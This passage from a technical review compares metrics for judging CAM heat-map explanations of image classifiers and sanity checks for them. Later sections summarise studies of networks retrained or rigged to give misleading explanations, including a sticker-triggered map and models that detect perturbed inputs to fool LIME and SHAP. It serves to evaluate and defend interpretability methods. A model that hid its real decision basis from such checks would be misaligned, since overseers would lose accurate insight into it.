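Poppi and colleagues did not include a control with random weights, which would have revealed the problem immediately. Such a control measures the score a method gets from the network's feature maps alone, whereas Fake-CAM shows that a useless map can score well.

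### ADCC

Poppi and colleagues responded to Fake-CAM with ADCC, which combines Average Drop with the map's brightness (Complexity) and its Coherency. Coherency compares the heat map $L$ of the original image with the heat map $L'$ of the image after masking with $L$:

$$\text{Coherency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \rho(L', L)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps differ only in scale and brightness. ADCC is the harmonic mean of Coherency, 1 − Complexity and 1 − Average Drop, so it is low whenever any one of the three is low. A method therefore can't make up for a blank white map with a perfect Average Drop.

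Fake-CAM has a Coherency of 1 and almost no drop, but 1 − Complexity is only 1/50,176, because one pixel out of 224 × 224 is dark. Its ADCC is

$$\frac{3}{1 + 50{,}176 + 1.0015} \approx 0.00006$$

or 0.01 per cent after rounding, which is the figure in the paper.

ADCC thus disqualifies Fake-CAM, but it also changes the ranking of the real methods. On ResNeXt-50, adding Byun and Lee's results to those of Poppi and colleagues gives this:

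| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 7.20 | 46.86 | 75.38 |
| Recipro-CAM | 13.70 | 37.36 | 79.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.06 | 25.57 | 76.09 |

Score-CAM ranks first by Average Drop and last by ADCC, and the same is true on ResNeXt-101. The two measures rank Score-CAM and Recipro-CAM in opposite order on all six networks.

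The reason is an exchange rate hidden in the formula. If $q$ is one of the three parts, a small change in $q$ changes ADCC by

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{ADCC}}{\partial q} = \frac{\text{ADCC}^2}{3q^2}$$

so the lowest part counts most. For Score-CAM on ResNeXt-50, 1 − Complexity is 0.53 and 1 − Average Drop is 0.93, and making the map one point darker is worth as much as reducing the Average Drop by three points. Nobody has argued that three to one is the right rate, and it is different for every method and network.

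Complexity also penalises large objects. Suppose a heat map marks exactly the pixels the network used, with a Coherency of 1 and no drop. If those pixels cover 20 per cent of the picture, the ADCC is 92. If they cover 70 per cent, it is 56, although the map is just as correct.

ADCC rankings have been applied more broadly than the experiments behind them support. Pham calls Recipro-CAM the current state of the art and lists ADCC values of 81.38 for it, 78.55 for Score-CAM and 76.4 for Grad-CAM. These are Byun and Lee's figures for ResNet-101 alone, and Score-CAM ranked first in their results for VGG-16.

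### A grey map that passes

Domeniconi and colleagues showed that ADCC can also give a high score to an uninformative map. Their HalfCAM is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which keep the rest at 0.5 when the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Like Fake-CAM, it does not depend on the picture, the class or the network.

HalfCAM's map has the value 0.5 everywhere, so multiplying a picture by it makes the picture fainter but leaves everything recognisable. Its Coherency is 1, since it always returns the same map, and its Complexity is 0.5. If the network's confidence doesn't fall, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 75 per cent. With an Average Drop of 20 per cent, it is 71 per cent. For comparison, Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-18 was 70 per cent in Poppi and colleagues' tests. Domeniconi and colleagues tried HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks and found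 that its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

Some versions of the test are even easier to fool. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way of enlarging feature maps, uses Average Drop, Average Gain and ADCC to compare the results. Its mask keeps a pixel at full strength wherever the heat map is above zero and blanks out the rest, so faint areas of the map preserve as much evidence as bright ones. If Complexity still depends on the map's own values, a map with 0.01 nearly everywhere would keep almost the whole image, have a Complexity near zero and get an ADCC above 99. The rule would also favor Score-CAM, whose softmax makes every weight positive. When the feature maps are taken after a ReLU, Score-CAM's map is above zero wherever any of them is active.

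### ROAD and ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues recommend replacing Average Drop with ROAD (Remove And Debias), an existing test that removes pixels in two opposite orders. One run removes the most important pixels first, and the other the least important first. A good map should make the confidence collapse in the first run and hold up in the second:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f\big(X^{\text{least}}_k\big) - f\big(X^{\text{most}}_k\big)\Big)$$

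Here $X^{\text{least}}_k$ is the image with the least important share $k$ of its pixels removed, $X^{\text{most}}_k$ is the image with the most important share removed, and $K$ contains 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The test replaces the removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding ones, to reduce the effect of off-distribution inputs without retraining the network.

If the confidence is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the run that removes the least important pixels first, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the run that removes the most important first, the differences are 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The ROAD score is their average, 0.6. A map of random values scores about zero on average, because both runs remove random pixels. HalfCAM's grey doesn't raise its score, because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels and nearly all of HalfCAM's are tied. Both runs also remove the same number of pixels for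 every method, so ROAD already includes the equal-pixel control.

Using only the order has a cost. Raising every value of a heat map to the power 1/8 turns 0.1 into 0.75, so a map with one clear bright spot becomes bright nearly everywhere, while the order of the pixels stays the same. In Domeniconi and colleagues' example, a Grad-CAM++ map had a ROAD of 0.71 before and after this change. They therefore combine ROAD with Coherency and Complexity:

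$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 in the same example.

ROAD can be negative when a map ranks the pixels worse than chance, and this can make the combined score too high. With a Coherency of 1, a Complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD of −0.5, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 − 2) = 3, although a good map can score at most 1. Software therefore has to set negative values of ROAD to zero.

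Domeniconi and colleagues compared the scores using their pictures of geometric shapes, where they know which pixels should matter. They ran ten explanation methods on four networks, measured how similar each heat map was to the true shape, and calculated how well each score tracked that similarity. ARCC tracked it best and Average Drop worst. They repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with removable body parts. This time they checked the scores against how well each explanation predicted the effect of removing a part. Average Drop was again last, and ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

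The most useful result here is that Average Drop came last on both datasets. The case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. The shapes dataset deliberately includes very small objects, and on such pictures a score that penalises bright maps will agree with the ground truth partly because the objects are small. On FunnyBirds the penalty made no clear difference. The study also applied all the CAM methods at the end of each network's first stage instead of at the usual last layer. Maps from the first stage are noisier, and a penalty for brightness may help more there.

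A change that adds no information can also raise ARCC. The same paper proposes RefineCAM, which multiplies the heat maps of several layers to get a finer one, and compares this product with the maps' geometric mean. The geometric mean of $N$ maps is the $N$-th root of their product, so both rank the pixels in the same order and must have the same ROAD. Yet the product has a higher ARCC for four of the five methods tested, for example 0.70 against 0.64 with Score-CAM. The difference comes entirely from Coherency and Complexity. The product is darker than its root, and ARCC gives the darker map the higher score.

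### How the scores rank the hybrids

Few studies report figures for both Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, but Jung and Oh tested both on VGG-16. Ablation-CAM was ahead in insertion, deletion and Increase in Confidence, and barely ahead in Average Drop on ImageNet. Score-CAM was clearly ahead only in Average Drop on PASCAL VOC, and Average Drop is the measure closest to its own weighting rule. On the same images, Score-CAM raised the confidence less often than Ablation-CAM did. Broad maps would produce both results, because they keep most of the evidence but seldom remove enough distraction to raise the confidence above its level on the full image. Grad-CAM++, whose maps are also broad, had a similarly low Average Drop on PASCAL VOC.

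A second comparison in *Towards Better Explanations* (2021), the supplement to Jung and Oh's paper, shows the same pattern. Increase in Confidence on ImageNet is 41.0 per cent for Ablation-CAM, 39.0 for Grad-CAM and 37.2 for Score-CAM. On PASCAL VOC, Score-CAM has a lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (9.79 against 13.53) but also a lower Increase in Confidence (40.8 against 46.5).

In the test with an unusable strip, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, the two hybrids were too close to separate.

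ADCC, ROAD and ARCC can't settle the matter yet. Poppi and colleagues, Byun and Lee, and Domeniconi and colleagues all left Ablation-CAM out of their comparisons, and Cai excluded both hybrids because of their running time. (Score-CAM would have taken more than 32 hours for ResNet-50, against 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.)

For Score-CAM alone, ARCC is less favorable than Average Drop. Among five CAM methods applied at the first stage of each network and tested on 1,000 ImageNet images, Score-CAM ranked first by ARCC on Swin-Tiny (0.41), fourth on VGG11 (0.24), joint last on ResNet18 (0.37) and last on ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.34). These figures don't apply to the last layer, where people normally use Score-CAM.

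### Boxes around objects

Many papers also compare heat maps with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. One common measure is the share of the map's brightness inside the box, as in the Score-CAM paper. Another turns the bright region into a box of its own, $B$, and compares it with the correct box $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

where the bars count pixels. IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

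Neither measure uses the network's output, so both can score the wrong map higher when the network relies on the background. Suppose a species of bird appears in the training pictures only among trees, and a classifier takes 60 per cent of its evidence for that species from the leaves. A faithful map has 40 per cent of its brightness on the bird. A map that highlights the bird rather than the leaves might have 90 per cent there and would score higher, although it hides that the classifier may fail on a bird in the snow.

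Domeniconi and colleagues give a medical example. If every X-ray with a tumour in the training set also has a small cross at the bottom, a network can learn to detect the cross instead of the tumour. The correct heat map then marks the cross and has no overlap with a box around the tumour. A doctor would probably call this a bad explanation, even though it would reveal the network's fault.

Draelos and Carin found a milder case in a real network. For a picture labelled "potted plant", Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant. HiResCAM, which gives the exact contributions for this kind of network, showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed to the class score. Scoring the two maps against a box around the plant would have ranked Grad-CAM's higher, even though it was the wrong one.

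Cai makes the same distinction with a class that isn't in the picture. The photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer, but the class to explain is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked least likely of all thousand classes. Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing, as it should. Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM, which discard negative gradients before adding up the feature maps, still highlighted the animals. They would do well in a test with boxes around the cat and the dog, even though they produce nearly the same heatmap whichever class is being explained. Score-CAM could have the same problem, because its softmax makes all its weights positive.

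Cai then recommends agreement with human logic as the more reliable way to judge a heat map. This has the same problem as the boxes, because a person who expects the network to look at the bird will prefer the map that hides the leaves. Localisation scores are a fair test of faithfulness only when the researcher has made sure that the network can't use anything outside the box. They are also the right measure when the goal is to find objects, as it was when Zhou and colleagues originally used CAM, and it doesn't matter how the classifier recognised them.

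## Whether the maps change when the model or the image is altered

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps of some popular explanation methods look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which can outline the bird in a photograph without using any network. They concluded that inspecting heat maps by eye is not enough, and proposed checking whether a map changes when the network does.

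### Scrambling the network

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recompute the heat map after each step. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others intact. In another test, they shuffle the labels of the training pictures, train a second network until it fits more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

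Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Grad-CAM passed, and its maps also became more disconnected on the network trained with shuffled labels. But Grad-CAM's result depends on how change is measured. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity scores under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. Smooth maps with large dark areas tend to resemble each other, which may explain Grad-CAM's high scores.

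Wang and colleagues ran the top-down test on Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and concluded that all three pass. They based this on example heat maps, without similarity scores, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye. Englebert and colleagues ran the test on Poly-CAM with VGG16 and described the changes in more detail. The maps stopped distinguishing between classes soon after the scrambling began in the classifier layers, but image features faded from the maps only as the scrambling moved down towards the input.

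No published randomisation test seems to include Ablation-CAM. In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues list such tests among the field's usual measures, but note that researchers measure robustness with different protocols.

### Why a pass proves little for CAM methods

Scrambling the chosen layer or any layer before it changes the feature maps, and therefore every weighted sum of them, even if all the weights are fixed at 1. Eigen-CAM would therefore pass the full test, although it ignores the class and the head. CAM methods differ in their weights, and only the first steps of the test, which scramble just the head, test the weights alone. There is one such step for ResNet-50's last convolutional layer and three for VGG-16's.

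The hybrids' formulas suggest how they should behave in these steps. A network with a random head typically gives each of the thousand classes a confidence near 0.001, whatever the picture. Score-CAM's masks then all get about the same weight, and the heat map becomes nearly the plain average of the feature maps. This may be a large change if Score-CAM uses the confidences directly as weights. But with a softmax over the confidences, the original map was already close to that average, so the map may change little and this version could fail.

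Ablation-CAM has a stranger problem. Take a linear head without a bias and reverse the sign of every weight in it. All evidence for the class becomes evidence against it. The class score $y$ and every drop $y - y_k$ change sign, so their ratio stays the same:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{-(y - y_k)}{-y} = \frac{y - y_k}{y}$$

The two networks rank the classes in opposite order, but their Ablation-CAM maps are identical. Grad-CAM's map would change to highlight the regions that used to count against the class.

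### Objections to the test, and a reply

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. They found that Guided Backpropagation does badly when they randomize the network's weights, but clearly beats plain gradients when they hide parts of the image and measure how much the network's confidence drops.

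One is that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero and so a similarity near zero, which the test counts as ideal. A method that returned fresh noise each time would get an excellent score. CAM maps contain little noise, so they are at a disadvantage.

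Another reason is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the skip connections carried most of the signal past that layer. The class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should change little. In a VGG-16 with random upper layers, areas of lake and lawn that had been irrelevant mostly stayed irrelevant, because the intact lower layers responded weakly to them.

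Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a layer has $n_L$ strong activations, each at least $K$ times as large as any of its $n_S$ weak ones, and the next weights are random with a mean of zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(K\sqrt{n_L/n_S}\Big)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, that is 6.3 per cent.

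Ablation-CAM counts activation strength twice when the head is linear. For the same head weight, a feature map five times as strong as another then has 25 times the influence on the heat map, and the probability falls to 1.3 per cent. Ablation-CAM should therefore keep highlighting the most active feature maps more often than Grad-CAM does when the head is scrambled.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map must depend on the network, but they recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. They suggest that scrambling from the input upwards might be more meaningful, because it removes the strong activations. For CAM methods, that would make the test even less informative, since it would change the feature maps from the first step.

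Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the pictures used. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a random network may highlight it because nothing else is there. The correct map highlights it too, so the similarity is not evidence for or against the method. To avoid this, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the one from a particular group of classes. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both pictures. In this setup, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did, so Yona and Greenfeld doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*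 (2021) adds that results also depend on how one draws the random weights.

Such pairs would suit the hybrids. Feature maps would be active on both pictures, so only the channel weights could darken the irrelevant one.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) answers some of these criticisms with two modified tests. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids similarity measures, which the paper describes as biased. Neither change is meant to fix the problem that CAM methods pass the tests whenever their feature maps change.

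### The boxer that the network no longer recognises

In the supplement to Ablation-CAM, Desai and Ramaswamy alter the image instead of the network. They took a photograph that VGG-16 classified as "boxer" with 42 per cent confidence and changed its pixels imperceptibly so that the confidence fell to 0.02 per cent. The Ablation-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, although the network was, in their words, "completely certain" that no boxer was present. They call this robustness to adversarial noise.

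That overstates the network's certainty. With a thousand classes, a network that spread its confidence equally would give each class 0.1 per cent, five times the 0.02 per cent here. Still, the network's prediction has changed completely while the heat map has not. If the map is supposed to explain the prediction, one could equally call this a failure.

Which reading is right depends on the class scores, which the supplement does not report for this picture. The confidence $P_c$ determines only the gap between the score for "boxer" and the combined scores of all the other classes:

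$$\ln\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \ln\sum_{j \ne c}\exp(S_j)$$

The gap fell by 8.2, from −0.32 to −8.52. At least two very different changes could have produced this drop. The numbers below assume an original score of 12.

| | Original picture | Another class rose | "Boxer" fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "boxer" | 12.00 | 12.00 | 3.80 |
| Combined scores of the others | 12.32 | 20.52 | 12.32 |
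| Confidence in "boxer" | 42% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If another class's score rose, the evidence for "boxer" is intact. Ablation-CAM explains the class score, not the confidence, so a map that still marks the dog is correct, but it doesn't help explain why the network made the mistake.

If the score for "boxer" fell from 12 to 3.8, the network lost about two-thirds of the score that the map is meant to explain, and an unchanged map is harder to defend. The software rescales the colours, so a score of 3.8 can produce as bright a picture as a score of 12. The loss may also be invisible because it comes from small changes across many feature maps. In a linear head with weights of 1 and −1, shifting the mean of each of 512 feature maps by 0.016 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 8.2. If the score fell below zero, the map's signs are reversed, so the dog may be bright because it now counts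 against "boxer".

Reporting the scores of "boxer" and of the new top class, before and after the attack, would do much to settle this. A map for a class unrelated to the picture, such as "keyboard", would be a useful control. If that map also marked the dog, it would mostly show where the feature maps are active. One could also apply Ablation-CAM to the new top class's score minus the score for "boxer", which should show what the attack added.

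A stable map is an advantage either way for someone who only wants to find the dog. But the supplement is weak evidence even for this advantage, because it shows only one picture and no Grad-CAM map for comparison.

### Networks retrained to mislead

Someone who wants to hide what a network relies on can also alter the network deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training ordinary ImageNet networks to produce misleading heat maps while still classifying correctly. In one experiment, they wanted Grad-CAM to highlight the frame of every picture, and they counted a map as fooled if it came close enough to that target.

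| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The effect carried over to validation images not used in training. In another experiment, Heo and colleagues largely swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in a VGG19. They note that Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test, so passing it does not protect a method from this kind of manipulation.

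Pixels were removed from 10,000 images to test whether retraining had changed what a DenseNet121 relied on. Removing them in the order of the original maps affected the original and retrained networks almost equally. The retrained network's misleading maps ranked the pixels less accurately than a random order did. The network still relied on the same parts of the image, and its new maps were wrong.

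Heo and colleagues did not test any hybrids. They attribute their success in manipulating the maps partly to gradients, which can differ greatly between two networks that classify the same pictures correctly. That explanation applies less directly to weights measured by removal, which reflect an actual change in the output. They also found SmoothGrad much harder to manipulate, and doing so convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. Like SmoothGrad, Score-CAM uses many altered copies of the image, so its weights may be harder to control than a single gradient.

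But the weights are only half of a CAM map, and the hybrids share the other half with Grad-CAM. At the output of ResNet50's last block, Grad-CAM's weights are exact because the head is linear. If retraining moves the map to the frame there, it must have moved the activity in the feature maps themselves. That is possible because each cell can depend on nearly the whole picture. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM would then add up the same displaced feature maps. (Heo and colleagues describe the layer only as the last block, so their ResNet50 result may or may not be a case of this.)

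Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* how much Grad-CAM depends on the feature maps. They added a feature map with very large values to a VGG-16 and arranged the later layers so that it had almost no effect on the class scores. Accuracy stayed at 71.59 per cent, but Grad-CAM displayed whatever they had put into the extra map, such as a smiley. In one version, the misleading map appeared only if the image contained a certain sticker.

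The tests covered only Grad-CAM, but we can predict the effect on the hybrids from their formulas. Score-CAM's weights come from a softmax over confidences, so no weight can be more than 2.72 times another. A planted map a million times as strong as each of the others would therefore outweigh all 512 of them together by a factor of at least 700, and Score-CAM would display the smiley.

Ablation-CAM does better at first because it gives the planted map little weight. In one of the manipulations, the planted map changes each class score by at most 0.01, so with a class score of 10 its weight is at most 0.001. But the map's activations can be so large that they fill the heat map even after being multiplied by this weight. The version that divides by the L1 norm would avoid this, because the planted map's total contribution to the heat map would equal the measured drop, which is at most 0.01.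 Recipro-CAM would be unaffected, because it doesn't multiply by feature maps and the softmax cancels the planted map's equal increase in all class scores.

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fine-tune four ImageNet networks to make their maps highlight the borders, then compare the heat maps of 5,000 images before and after. They include Score-CAM but not Ablation-CAM. Their own method, which takes the gradient of the difference between a class's score and those of its competitors, is meant to resist such manipulation, and they report that it does so better than Grad-CAM. The experiment measures only how much a map changes, and a small change is not an advantage if the fine-tuning altered what the network uses.

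Some researchers consider insertion and deletion scores unsuitable for judging manipulated networks, because these scores measure the response to missing pixels. The pixel-removal experiment of Heo and colleagues suggests otherwise, since the misleading maps did worse than random. A user who suspects manipulation could try the same check, as long as the network treats altered images the way it treats normal ones.

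### Networks that recognise altered inputs

A manipulated model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided by race or gender alone on real cases but used harmless features on inputs that looked artificial, as perturbed inputs often do. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP identified race or gender as important.

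These experiments used tabular data on reoffending, crime and credit, and did not test any CAM method. *SHLIME* (2025), which looks for a defence, also studies LIME and SHAP on the reoffending data. Nobody seems to have tried this on a hybrid.

The same reasoning applies to Score-CAM, which measures every weight on a masked picture. A network could easily learn to recognise large faded areas. A classifier could, for example, identify a bird by the leaves behind it but switch to judging by the bird itself whenever a picture looks masked. Score-CAM would then give high weights to the feature maps that respond to the bird, and the leaves would fade from the heat map. Average Drop, insertion and deletion also use altered pictures, so they might well confirm the false map. However, the network's response to masks controls only the weights, which limits the deception. It would achieve very little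 if the weights came from a softmax over confidences, because they would be nearly equal.

Ablation-CAM is much less exposed to a model that detects altered images, because the network sees the original picture. Only the head could react to the blank feature map. A linear head can't treat a blank map as a special case, but the fully connected layers of a VGG-16 could in principle, if the missing feature is active in every real picture.
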